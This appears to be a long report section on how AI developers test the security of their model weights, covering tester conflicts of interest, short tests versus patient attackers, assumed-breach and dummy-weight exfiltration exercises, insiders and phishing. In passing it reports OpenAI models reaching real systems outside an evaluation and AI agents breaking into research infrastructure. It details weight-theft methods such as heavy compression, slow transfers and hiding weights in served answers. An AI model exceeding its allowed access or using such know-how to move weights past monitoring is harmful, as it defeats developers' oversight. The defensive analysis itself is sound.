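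Sequoia also co-led Cathedral's $160 million round with Andreessen Horowitz, according to Constantin. Sequoia therefore has money in two firms that work for OpenAI, and both investments are worth more if OpenAI stays a satisfied customer. This is a reason to ask who owns the testers and whether they also hold shares in the client, though it isn't evidence that either firm has softened a finding.

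AI developers sometimes invest in security testing companies. RunSybil, whose AI agents hack company software to find its weaknesses, raised $40 million in March 2026. Goldman (2026) lists the Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and Menlo Ventures, among the backers. OpenAI's first security hire founded RunSybil. Goldman does not report that RunSybil tests either developer, but if RunSybil did test Anthropic, it would be reporting on one of its backers.

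A newer kind of tie arises when a testing firm relies on an AI developer's models for its work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that OpenAI was expanding a programme that builds its most capable cybersecurity models into security firms' products and services. In October, the testing firm TrustedSec said it had joined OpenAI's partner network and planned to use the models in penetration tests and red-team exercises for its clients, where OpenAI approved. This is fine when the client is a bank, but a firm that has built its business around these models would depend on OpenAI's continued approval while testing OpenAI's own security.

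An incident in July 2026 showed how these relationships affect what the public learns. In separate evaluations by Irregular and by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI models reached real systems outside the test. Irregular notified OpenAI, its client, and OpenAI (2026) published an account that attributed the access to a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing environment. OpenAI also said it looked forward to taking part in a white paper Irregular was writing on how to run such tests safely. The institute, which is part of the British government, published its own account. Both evaluators may have been equally frank with OpenAI, but readers could more easily compare the company's account with the evaluator's in the institute's case.

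The ties extend to research on evaluators. Google supported the study by Hurel and colleagues, who consulted experts including Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo and staff of leading AI developers. In a field this small, it would be hard to find a group of experts with no connection to it.

### Why a paid tester may still look hard

Security testers argue that both they and their clients have reasons to want weaknesses found. Testers earn their peers' admiration by breaking in, and a firm that keeps reporting nothing will not attract good staff or demanding clients. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would rather learn of a weakness from a contractor than from a theft. The employee who buys the test often works in security and may need alarming findings to win a bigger budget.

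Hacktron's story supports this answer up to a point. Hacktron publicly embarrassed OpenAI and soon became its partner. But it built that reputation with a bounty report on work that OpenAI had not commissioned. Testers under contract usually may not publish what they find, so future clients cannot see whether they search well or what flaws they miss. A tester would suffer for missing a flaw only if a thief used it, the developer noticed the theft, the theft became public and somebody traced it to a system within the test's scope.

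The prospect of repeat business can encourage testers to be thorough or lenient, depending on who at the client decides on the renewal. If the head of security decides, thorough testers should do well. If executives decide and want a reassuring sentence for a product launch or a share sale, lenient testers may do better. The audit market in Gujarat also had repeat customers, and auditors there ended up charging less than an honest measurement cost.

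A clean report deserves more trust when the developer ordered the test to find weaknesses it could fix, paid for enough days of testing and had no plan to publish the outcome, but outsiders rarely see such reports.

### Remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of firms | New testers bring new methods, and no firm gets too comfortable | The client still picks and pays each one |
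| Payment from a pool | The client cannot reward or punish through the fee | The client may still choose the firm |
| Selection by a third party | The client cannot shop for a lenient firm | The client still influences the scope and comments on the draft |
| Checks on the testers | Careless work carries a risk of exposure | Flaws that the testers and the checkers both miss |
| Publication of the contract terms | Readers can discount the result | The incentives themselves |

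Rotation is the easiest to arrange but has the weakest record. Gujarat's old scheme barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the false readings continued because each new firm still wanted the plant's business. In security tests, rotation also brings in people with different skills, but with every change of firm, another group learns how the developer protects its weights.

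Selection by a third party and payment from a pool have much better support, provided that they are combined with back-checks, because Duflo and colleagues tested that combination. For AI, a government body could vet half a dozen firms, draw one at random for each test and pay it a fixed fee from a levy on developers. Vetting would answer the objection that random assignment gives secrets to strangers. The fee would have to cover serious work, as it did in Gujarat, and the testers should get it whatever they find. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies is a precedent for paying regardless of findings, since it required payment upfront. An industry association could run such a scheme sooner than a government could, but developers would then fund and govern the body that selects their testers.

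Checking the testers' work is harder than rechecking a chimney's pollution, but possible. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the person it pays reports the change. The equivalent in security is to plant a weakness. The body in charge might create an account with excessive permissions that leads to a dummy file of weights, and tell only one or two people at the developer. If the planted account was within the testers' scope and they report finding nothing, their report is much weaker evidence of security. The weakness has to be hard enough to find that the test is informative, and somebody has to watch it constantly and remove it afterwards, because a real intruder could find it too.

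A developer could publish the contract terms without anyone else's cooperation and without helping a thief. It could state who chose the firm and from how many candidates, how many days it paid for, whether any payment depended on the result, who could change the draft report, and what other business, investment or supply ties connected the two companies. It could also state what share of the firm's income it provided, since a small firm that gets half its revenue from one client is in a very different position from a firm that would lose little if that client left.

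## Short tests and attackers who can wait

Even a well-chosen team of testers with a generous scope has to stop when the client stops paying. A thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, can keep trying for as long as the weights seem worth having.

### How long tests last and what they cost

A basic test takes about two weeks. *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment*, a fact sheet from the US Department of Homeland Security, describes a service with one week of attacks from outside the network and one week from inside, followed by ten days for the report. Most commercial red-team exercises run for two to four weeks and some for six, according to *DORA TLPT vs penetration test*, an online guide to the EU's financial rules (doratlpt.pages.dev). These figures are a rule of thumb, not survey data.

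The threat-led tests that the EU requires of large banks include at least 12 weeks of active testing. Preparation and reporting take much longer. Copla's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Requirements* puts the whole process at six to twelve months, and other estimates go up to 18. Cost estimates also vary. Securify's *The CISO's guide to Threat-Led Penetration Testing* gives a typical cost of €100,000 to €150,000, while BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190* gives €150,000 to €500,000. The Dutch and German central banks' *TIBER Short Read* gives no figure. It explains that the cost varies with the institution and its scope, and it includes staff time and repairs as well as the testers' fees.

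Copla says an external team needs a leader with at least five years' experience and supporting members with at least two years each, so three people is about the minimum. Three people working full time for 12 weeks would work a total of 180 days. At Securify's price, that is €550 to €850 a day for each tester, before paying the intelligence firm. This seems low for such experienced people, so either the price leaves something out or the testers do not work full time. The 12 weeks may therefore be elapsed time rather than full-time work.

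An ordinary penetration test with two testers working for ten days would cost $40,000, assuming a rate of $2,000 per tester per day. The table compares the effort in each kind of test with that of RAND's attacker classes. The team sizes for the tests are assumptions, and the attackers' figures are modest readings of RAND's definitions.

| Operation | People | Weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
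| Penetration test | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red-team exercise | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Threat-led test, minimum length | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Criminal gang (OC3) | 10 | 13 | 130 |
| Standard state operation (OC4) | 100 | 52 | 5,200 |
| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | 1,000 | 156 | 156,000 |

On these numbers, the threat-led test involves less than 1% of the labour in a standard state operation. The testers may have documentation and help that would take an outsider months to replace, but no plausible adjustment for this would close a gap that large.

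### How long intruders stay

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes yearly figures on "dwell time", the number of days between an intruder's entry and when the victim discovers it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

Two weeks, the length of a basic penetration test, is too short to be realistic, even though it matches the overall median of fourteen days. That median includes many criminals who want a quick payment and soon reveal themselves. Someone stealing weights, like a spy, would rather the developer never found out, and the median for espionage was 122 days, about five weeks longer than the minimum threat-led test. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives them continued access to network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many companies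 delete their logs after 90 days, so they could not reconstruct how such an intruder got in.

Even these figures probably understate the time a patient attacker has. Dwell time starts at entry, so it excludes preparation, whereas testers have to fit both preparation and intrusion into their contract period. The figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions.

Some state campaigns have lasted far longer. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they linked to the Chinese government, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies thought the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure rather than stealing files, but attackers who want model weights would also benefit from keeping access until a better model is finished.

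### What an attacker can wait for

An attacker who can wait may be able to use a software flaw discovered in May, which testers who finished in March could not have tried. Exploited flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of Mandiant's cases. Kutscher estimates that, on average, attackers now start using a flaw about seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. Even a developer that installs every update on the day it appears is exposed for that week.

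An attacker can also wait for a careless change. SpecterOps (2026), a security firm that attacks clients' systems with their permission, describes companies where configuration decisions from five years ago persist and nobody fully understands the result. A short test can in principle find these old decisions, but it is likely to miss temporary mistakes. Suppose an engineer accidentally opens a storage folder to the whole company and a colleague notices two weeks later. If this happens at a random point in the year, a three-week test overlaps with it about one time in ten. Even then, the testers have to look in the right folder, while an attacker with a foothold can check it every day.

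New employees create similar opportunities. They do not yet know whose voice to expect on the phone, and voice phishing, in which an attacker talks a victim into giving access, accounted for 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Some new employees are attackers themselves, such as the North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. The median time to discover them was also 122 days. Recruiting someone who already works at the company can take even longer, because the recruiter must first find a person with a grievance or a debt and win their trust.

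Attackers can also take a slower route, through a target's suppliers. According to the US government, Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into the software company SolarWinds by September 2019. SolarWinds customers began receiving tampered updates in spring 2020, and the campaign became public only that December. A three-week test of one of those customers in January 2020 would have ended before the tampered software arrived.

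A client can imitate some of these events with leg-ups. The EU rules allow them because testers work within limits of time, money, ethics and law, according to the recitals in Springlex's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025). For example, the control team could give the testers a new employee's password. The test then shows how far an attacker could get with the password, but not how long it would take to obtain it. A short test cannot reproduce a flaw that does not exist yet, a mistake that an engineer will make next month, the months of persuasion that turn a loyal employee into a thief, or the secret takeover of a supplier.

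Short tests are still worth buying. If testers reach the weights in eight days, the developer knows it has a problem without another twelve weeks of testing. De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank recommend smaller exercises before a full threat-led test, so that the number of findings stays manageable. Time helps an intruder only if the defenders fail to remove them. In two US red-team exercises, one group of defenders stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes, while another received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

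### Continuous testing

The obvious remedy is to keep testing. On 26 March 2025, OpenAI announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* that it had hired SpecterOps to carry out "realistic simulated attacks across our infrastructure", including its corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI called the assessments continuous and said they would help it find vulnerabilities and improve its detection and response.

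This scope is broader than most because it covers live systems and the defenders' reactions, which many contracts leave out. But OpenAI did not give the number of testers, their hours or an end date, and it did not mention model weights as a target. Testing described as "continuous" can involve little work. One tester who attacks every Friday puts in about ten person-weeks a year, while three testers put in twelve during a single four-week exercise.

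Two later announcements gave neither the length of the tests nor their findings. In April 2026, SpecterOps (2026) named OpenAI among the organisations it had worked with, in a post about getting access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. By June, SpecterOps was also a partner in OpenAI's programme for supplying such models to security firms.

In July 2026, 16 months after the announcement of continuous testing, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that they combined previously unknown flaws with leaked account credentials. The incident shows that a leading developer can run a continuous testing programme and still have a usable route through its systems. It does not show that SpecterOps did poor work, because outsiders don't know what it found or whether it was allowed to attack the research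 systems, which the announcement did not list.

OpenAI then tightened its controls and introduced more "continuous security testing", as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* describes this as using AI models to run automated tests that check whether workloads and networks are properly isolated. These tests are useful but much narrower than an exercise in which a human team pursues a goal across the company, though OpenAI has called both "continuous".

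OpenAI has also tested in short bursts. In one company-wide sprint in 2026, more than 250 people searched over 100 service areas for vulnerabilities and fixed them. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The staff had begun by collecting existing reports into one list, so some of these issues may have been old findings, and the number is better evidence of a backlog than of what the sprint discovered. OpenAI plans to make this cycle of searching and fixing permanent, and in November it announced another sprint with the outside firm Cathedral.

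Continuous testing covers new flaws and careless changes fairly well, provided that the testers look again after each one. It covers attacks through bribery or suppliers much less well, because consent and law limit what testers can do however long their contract lasts. If the same team stays for years, the defenders may also come to recognise its habits, which makes the exercise a poorer guide to how they would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

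### More attempts for both sides

AI agents have made person-weeks a less reliable measure of effort, because they can get through more code in a week than human testers could easily read. The financial technology company Ramp used agents to find and fix about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the changes, according to the *Defense Factory playbook*. In a five-day sprint on open-source software, researchers using OpenAI's models found hundreds of potential issues, which led to dozens of accepted fixes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*.

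But raw counts exaggerate the gain. In OpenAI's sprint, 37% of findings were duplicates, and agents could reproduce only 19.5% of findings on running software. Some of the findings they could not reproduce may still have been real, since a test environment with missing parts can hide a flaw. Even so, a developer that reports thousands of AI-generated findings may have found fewer ways to break in than that number suggests.

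Suppose that an AI model, working with one researcher, finds a serious weakness in a published encryption method after 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, or roughly $1,700 an hour. That $100,000 would pay for 50 days of a human tester's work at the rate assumed above, and it is a tenth of the budget RAND assumes for a criminal gang.

But such a search is only an analogy for breaking into a company. When the full method is public, the model can try any number of ideas without anyone noticing, and whether an attack works can be settled mathematically. An intruder in a developer's network sees only part of it, each failed attempt may alert someone, and the network may change overnight. The analogy fits better where a thief can get a copy of the software that a developer uses to store or serve its weights, because an agent can then search the copy for flaws in private for months. A company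 may also be an easier target in one way, since a leaked password can let a thief in without any new discovery.

Developers have an advantage over attackers because they can give AI agents their source code and they have the strongest models first. OpenAI calls this head start the "defender's window" and warns that it is closing as models with downloadable weights improve. SpecterOps argues that AI is also shortening the time between a break-in and serious damage, which leaves defenders less time to respond to an alarm.

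AI agents make it cheaper to repeat a test, but they cannot find a mistake that has not been made yet. A developer that once paid for a human test every year can have agents repeat the routine parts after each software release, and keep its human testers for the routes that need judgement or deception. Thieves can also use agents to recheck the developer's defences just as often.

### What to ask about duration

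Someone who reads that a developer "continuously tests its security" should first ask how many person-weeks the testers spent attacking, excluding planning and report-writing. If the testers used AI agents, the developer should also state which models they used, how many hours the agents ran and how much they cost. In twelve person-weeks, testers with agents running day and night may examine far more code than testers without them, but they probably won't make more telephone calls to employees.

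A test's calendar time should be reported separately from its total effort. Twelve person-weeks can mean 12 people for one week or one person for three months, and only the longer test leaves much chance for a new flaw to appear or a new employee to join. The dates also show whether the test covered risky moments, such as the opening of a training cluster or a move to a new cloud provider.

The developer should then say which changes trigger another test. The EU's financial rules require a threat-led test about every three years, so a bank that meets only the 12-week minimum has testers at work less than 8% of the time. Three years is a very long interval for an AI developer, because it may replace its leading model several times in that period and move the weights each time. If it tested its storage systems in January and copied a new model to a different cluster in June, the January result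 would provide almost no evidence about the new copy's security.

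## Tests that start from inside the company

In an assumed-breach test, the developer gives testers access that an attacker might already have gained, such as an employee's account, and they see how far they can get with it. Testers who have only a few weeks might otherwise spend all of them trying to get in. If they failed, the developer still wouldn't know how well it protects its weights from someone who already has a password.

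The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and publishes reports on some of them. In 2022, it spent three months attacking a large operator that already ordered regular penetration tests and acted on the results (CISA, 2023). The team found nothing easy to exploit among more than three million internet addresses. It then sent tailored emails to seven employees, and two of them ran its program. After a second round of emails, the team took over the domain, the system that manages accounts and permissions across the network, and moved between sites without the defenders noticing. An external test that banned deception would probably have given this operator a clean report, which would have been accurate about the systems exposed to the internet but missed the weaknesses inside the network.

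An assumed-breach test gives testers access that a thief would first have to obtain, so its result is conditional on a thief obtaining that access. The chance of theft by a given route is roughly the chance that an attacker gets the starting access, times the chance that they then reach the weights, times the chance that they get the weights out before anyone stops them. An external test mainly helps estimate the first of these chances, while an assumed-breach test helps estimate the other two. Suppose that testers with a researcher's account succeed every time. If 200 people hold such accounts and each independently has a 1% chance per year of losing control of theirs, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

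### Five places to start

| Starting point | What the testers receive | What it means if they reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen employee laptop | A working company laptop, locked or already logged in | One lost or infected machine could be enough |
| Researcher's account | The usual rights to run experiments and load models | Rights meant for research also allow theft |
| Administrator | Control over accounts, storage or installed software | One person can get round the other controls |
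| Contractor | An account limited to one project, perhaps used from an outside machine | The limits on outsiders do not hold |
| Cloud provider's employee | Rights over the machines underneath the developer's software | The developer's own permissions do not protect the weights from its host |

A test that starts from a locked laptop mainly tests the disk encryption and login, while one that starts from an unlocked laptop with the owner's security key still plugged in tests the network behind it. Starting with the access of a cloud provider's employee requires the provider's consent, and the provider would probably want to set aside machines that no other customer uses.

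A successful attack is more worrying if the testers started with little access, such as the contractor's account, than if they started with an administrator's. A failed attack is more reassuring the more access they had at the start. A failed attempt from an administrator's account covers most of what a laptop thief could do, but not all, because companies often watch administrators more closely than anyone else. A developer that can test from only one starting point should probably choose a researcher's account, since many people hold one and the job requires access to models.

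### What CISA's testers did once inside

None of the organisations in CISA's reports is an AI developer, and most of the exercises began outside the network. The reports are still useful here because they mostly describe what happened after the testers got in.

In 2023 a CISA team ran an exercise of about eight months against a large federal agency, without notice, imitating a foreign state's hackers. The team got in through a web server that the agency had not updated, and separately through a phishing email. CISA reports that the team took over the agency's whole Windows domain, crossed into a partner organisation, and confirmed that it could reach the agency's most sensitive servers. After five months the defenders did not appear to be investigating the team, so it revealed itself and spent the remaining three months working with them to improve detection.

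The agency had evidence of the intrusion. Its security software had quarantined several of the testers' tools, but the defenders did not always check those alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without telling the security team. A fault in one of the testers' tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic through the network in one afternoon, and the monitoring did not flag it as unusual.

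The defenders did better in another exercise, which lasted about three months at a critical-infrastructure operator. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that the red team tried phishing, which failed, and then got in through a back door on a web server, probably left over from the operator's own programme for outside vulnerability reports. About two weeks later, the team controlled the domain. It went on to reach several sensitive business systems but found no path to the network that held the industrial devices. The defenders hunted the team for weeks and cut its access down to four machines, until the organisers asked them to stand down so that the exercise could continue. But they had started hunting because CISA officially warned the operator about the hole the team had used, so the exercise is better evidence of how they respond to a warning than of whether they would have noticed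 a thief by themselves.

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two simultaneous exercises, one of which, at a water utility, became an assumed-breach test. Three employees clicked on malicious links, and the defenders isolated their machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The utility's IT staff then ran the testers' program on a chosen internal machine, eWeek reports. From there the testers found a readable password, took over the domain and gained access to every employee's mailbox. If the exercise had ended when the defenders isolated the three machines, the utility would have had an excellent result without learning that an attacker could take over the domain from a single machine.

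The other organisation, a government services body, never detected the team. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, the testers read the security staff's email to check that nobody had noticed them. Analysts looked at some alerts the team had caused, but could not work out who owned the system involved and marked the activity as a false alarm. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, adds that the software had rated the alerts low or medium severity, while some of the false alarms that swamped the analysts were rated high. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from the water industry's security network, credits the utility's speed to defenders who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act.

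These cases cannot give a failure rate for AI companies, which may have better-paid defenders and newer systems. But the testers in the 2026 exercises needed no zero-days. They relied on poor settings, exposed passwords and excessive permissions, which an AI developer's research cluster may also have.

### A dummy file the size of the weights

CISA has already tried a small version of a weight-theft test in two exercises at critical-infrastructure operators. At the end of both, its team staged 13 events that defenders should have reacted to, including sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. In 2022, nobody reacted to the transfer or to nine of the other events. In the later exercise, a server that relays outgoing traffic probably blocked the first attempt, but a second attempt succeeded by sending the data in smaller pieces. The defenders cut off the machine hours later.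 A developer that had recorded only the first attempt would have concluded that its controls worked.

An AI developer could run the same test with a dummy file as large as its weights. A big open-weight model would be a good choice because it is already public and the testers can check that their stolen copy runs. Staff would store it beside the real weights, with the same permissions, encryption and monitoring rules. If the monitoring software recognises real weights by a label, the dummy needs that label too. Otherwise the testers might not trigger an alarm that a real theft would.

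A small control team then grants the starting access and notes the time, without telling the defenders. The testers look for the dummy file and try to send it to a machine outside the company's network. The developer should own that machine too, so that the real weights don't leak if the testers send them by mistake. Anyone who can open the dummy file can probably open the files stored near it, so the control team has to watch throughout and stop the testers if they touch the wrong one.

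When a control blocks the testers, they record the block and try another way. If the defenders respond, the control team lets them finish, because removing one stolen account while leaving two others does not end the theft. The control team can then put the testers back inside, as the water utility did, to test the next layer. Afterwards it compares the testers' log with the defenders'. CISA's team at the second operator lacked this help. It could not fully see how the operator had reacted to the 13 events, and it had no neutral observers to assess the response.

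A reader needs these measurements to use the result as evidence:

- the starting access, and how long the testers took to reach the file from it;
- how much of the file left the network, by what kind of channel and over how many hours;
- every attempt, including the failures, and which control blocked each one;
- when the first alert appeared, when a person first looked at it, and when somebody cut off the testers;
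- whether the testers still had any access after that;
- what the defenders knew beforehand, including any tip-off during the exercise;
- how many unrelated alerts the defenders had to handle in the same period;
- what the defenders would have had to shut down to stop the theft.

The last item matters because a disruptive response is likely to be slow. At the second operator, fully removing the testers would have meant shutting down a server that hundreds of systems depended on, and someone would have had to be willing to order that, even outside working hours.

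Reports should list the three alert times separately because "detected" can describe any of them. For example, the second operator's security software stopped the testers' phishing program and raised an alert, but nobody read it. One run can't give a reliable response time. Several runs, some at night or during a holiday, would show the slowest response, which matters more than the average because a thief can choose when to start.

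NVIDIA recommends a permanent version of the dummy file, called a "canary model", which raises an alert if an unauthorised user opens it. A canary may detect a real intruder between exercises, but an alert does not show that the defenders could stop a transfer in time.

### How long two terabytes take to leave

If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief would need about 44 hours to send them out at 100 megabits per second. Limiting the rate to 10 megabits per second would increase that to 18.5 days. Anthropic lists a limit on outbound bandwidth among its controls.

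| Size of the file | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes, the full weights | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
| 500 gigabytes, a quarter | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| 125 gigabytes, a sixteenth | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 20 gigabytes, a hundredth | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The limit only slows the transfer, so it protects the weights only if the defenders notice the transfer and stop it before it finishes. If they take five hours, a thief limited to 100 megabits per second gets 225 gigabytes, about 11% of the full file, and part of a model is worth far less than the whole. But if the thief has first compressed the weights to 125 gigabytes, the transfer finishes more than two hours before the defenders stop it.

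Even under the slower limit, the longest intrusions would last long enough to complete the transfer. To make a two-terabyte transfer take 122 days, Mandiant's median duration for espionage intrusions, the developer would have to limit the total outgoing rate to about 1.5 megabits per second.

A model's security therefore depends partly on how far a thief can compress it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, and developers commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. A thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later by retraining. The researchers shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on a standard test of knowledge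 fell by only 1.6%.

The leading models are far larger, and the evidence for them is weaker. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals even under much heavier compression, and suggested that a 160-fold reduction may be possible. They infer this from how closely the weights match, which does not guarantee that the recovered model would work as well. Still, a developer that bases its limit on the full file size is assuming that a thief won't compress the file at all.

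The same researchers model whether a thief can finish transferring the weights before being caught. If the defenders have a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day and the transfer takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 5% daily chance of detection and a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief sending the full two terabytes succeeds about 39% of the time. A thief sending a sixteenth of that needs little more than a day and succeeds about 94% of the time. In practice, the daily chance of detection would depend on the transfer speed, because slower transfers attract less attention.

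The limit also has to apply to all machines combined, because if each machine has its own limit, a thief who controls ten of them can send ten times as much. A storage system that never deals with customers can have a limit close to zero, but a serving machine has to keep sending out answers. Brown and colleagues assume a thief who hides the weights in those answers and sends them to accounts the thief controls. Network limits also don't slow down an employee who copies the file to a drive and carries it out of the building.

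A dummy-weight test should include a compressed version of the file and count its removal as a theft. The testers should try both slow and fast transfers, because monitoring that catches two terabytes leaving in two days may miss the same amount leaving over several months.

### Careless, malicious and trusted staff

"Insider" covers people who pose quite different problems, and an exercise imitates some of them better than others.

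Careless staff are the easiest insiders to imitate because they have no plan to conceal. The developer can recreate a typical mistake, such as leaving a password in a shared folder, and see what it exposes. CISA's team at the federal agency found a file of administrators' passwords that a former employee had left on an open share, and two of the accounts in it had kept the same passwords for over eight years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about research methods and know-how, which an employee can give away in conversation, and found that the experts considered human and personnel risks highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. An employee can't give away two terabytes of weights by talking, so careless talk endangers weights less than careless handling of passwords and copies.

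A malicious employee who cannot access the weights has to gain access first, and this leaves traces defenders can look for. They may request rights their job does not need or borrow a colleague's login. A tester with an ordinary employee's account can try the same things. If the company requires a second person to approve access, the exercise should record how often colleagues approve a plausible request without asking questions.

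Staff with standing access do not need to break in. To test this case, a researcher who already works with the weights copies the dummy during a normal day, using the usual tools, and then tries to get it out. The monitoring has to distinguish this from honest work. If 500 people each load a model ten times a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of those events, defenders get 50 false alarms a day and may go years without a real theft. Anthropic's security claim for weights does not cover theft by such staff.

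A volunteer in this role cannot imitate a real thief's motive. Real insiders may have debts, a grievance or a foreign contact, and a manager or colleague might notice the change in them. The volunteer has none of these, so the exercise doesn't test whether anyone would act on the warning signs. Because the volunteer doesn't fear prison, they may also take risks that many real employees would not.

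An insider's patience is just as hard to reproduce in a test. An employee who removed two terabytes over 250 working days would take 8 gigabytes a day, the amount that the federal agency's monitoring failed to flag in one afternoon. With 16-fold compression, half a gigabyte a day would be enough. An insider could also spend months learning which actions trigger alerts, or wait for a promotion that brings better access.

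An outside tester with a borrowed account lacks the trust that employees build with colleagues over years. A staff volunteer can use that trust, but will probably hesitate to lie to friends for an exercise, and the company may not want them to. Either tester may therefore fail where a colleague of five years with a convincing story would have succeeded.

A developer can fill part of this gap with its own records. It can count the people with standing access to the weights, check how many of them used it in the past three months, and measure how quickly it removes access when someone resigns or changes jobs. If 300 people have access and 40 used it, the developer can withdraw the other 260 permissions without waiting for an exercise.

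## Testing offices, data centres and staff against physical intrusion and deception

In an assumed-breach test, the developer gives the testers a laptop or a password. In a physical test, the testers try to get one by entering a building, and in a deception test they try to persuade someone to hand one over. AI developers seem to have published almost no results from physical or deception tests, so the best measurements come from a hospital system and airports.

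### From the front door to the weights

Physical testers may follow an employee through a door or arrive posing as a contractor. An office normally holds no full copy of the weights, so testers look for something that could help them reach the weights, such as an unattended laptop whose owner is still logged in. A thief using that laptop would have its owner's access until someone noticed.

Testers may also leave a device behind. A small computer attached to the office network can keep a connection open after they have gone. A hidden recorder picks up conversations, which may reveal who has access to the weights, where the next training cluster will be or which security problems the company hasn't fixed.

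An intruder in a data centre can stand next to the machines that hold the weights. Stealing one drive should achieve little if the developer encrypts its drives and spreads the weights over many of them. A running machine is a greater risk because it has to decrypt the weights to use them. Someone who gained control of one could copy two terabytes to a portable drive at a gigabyte per second in about 33 minutes, compared with 44 hours over a network limited to 100 megabits per second. A test of the building should therefore record how long the testers stayed beside the machines before anyone challenged them.

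A thief could get tampered equipment into a building without going inside, by having it delivered. Testers can send a harmless but altered device and see whether staff check it against an order before installing it. If staff installed a real thief's device, the attack would start inside the building, on a machine that the developer trusts.

Deception tests usually begin with phishing, in which an email lures an employee into typing a password or running a program. A tester may also call the help desk, pose as a researcher who has lost a phone, and ask to register a new one for logging in. If the help desk agrees, the caller gains access to the researcher's account and possibly permission to load models. Voice-cloning software makes the request more convincing, and interviews with executives provide plenty of samples. Calling back on a number already on file is a good defence, so the test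 should record how often staff do that rather than whether they found the voice suspicious.

A fraudulent job applicant could gain the most access, because once they were hired the company would give them a laptop, an account and time to use them. Testers can check whether recruiters notice a forged work history, or notice that the person who starts work is not the person they interviewed. Testers usually have to stop before taking a real job, so they rarely learn what an impostor could reach after six months of employment.

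### Two sets of measured results

The largest randomised test of phishing training found little benefit. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month study that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who had not. The study also tested "embedded" training, which appears when someone clicks on a simulated phishing link. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reports that training reduced the rate at which employees fell for the emails by only 1.7% overall. One likely reason is that about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the embedded training material, according to HR Dive.

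Over the whole trial, 56% of employees clicked at least one malicious link, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*. If everyone had received all ten emails and been equally likely to click each one, the click rate would be about 8% per email. This is only a rough average, because some people clicked much more often than others. At 8%, a thief who emailed 50 employees would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one click. If training reduced the rate to 6%, that chance would still be about 95%.

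A low click rate is therefore weak evidence that a developer could withstand phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of another company, also found that embedded training did not make staff more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. But employees who reported suspicious emails allowed the company to detect new campaigns quickly, and they kept reporting over long periods. The more useful results of a phishing test are therefore how soon the first employee reported the email, how soon the defenders acted, and whether a stolen password was enough to log in. Engineers at an AI developer may be warier than hospital staff, but someone trying to steal the weights would also put more effort into the email.

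The best-known figures on physical security come from US airports. In 2015, undercover staff from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%, according to results leaked that June. In one case an alarm went off, but the officer who searched the tester missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

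That rate does not carry over to data centres, because airport staff screen huge crowds in a hurry, while a data-centre guard sees few people and can turn away anyone who isn't on a list. But both jobs require staying alert for something that almost never happens, and an outsider who saw the airport's scanners and uniforms would not have guessed 96%. The number of attempts also makes the result unusually informative, since a developer that orders one break-in at one office learns whether that attempt worked but not how often such attempts work.

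### The recording device at OpenAI

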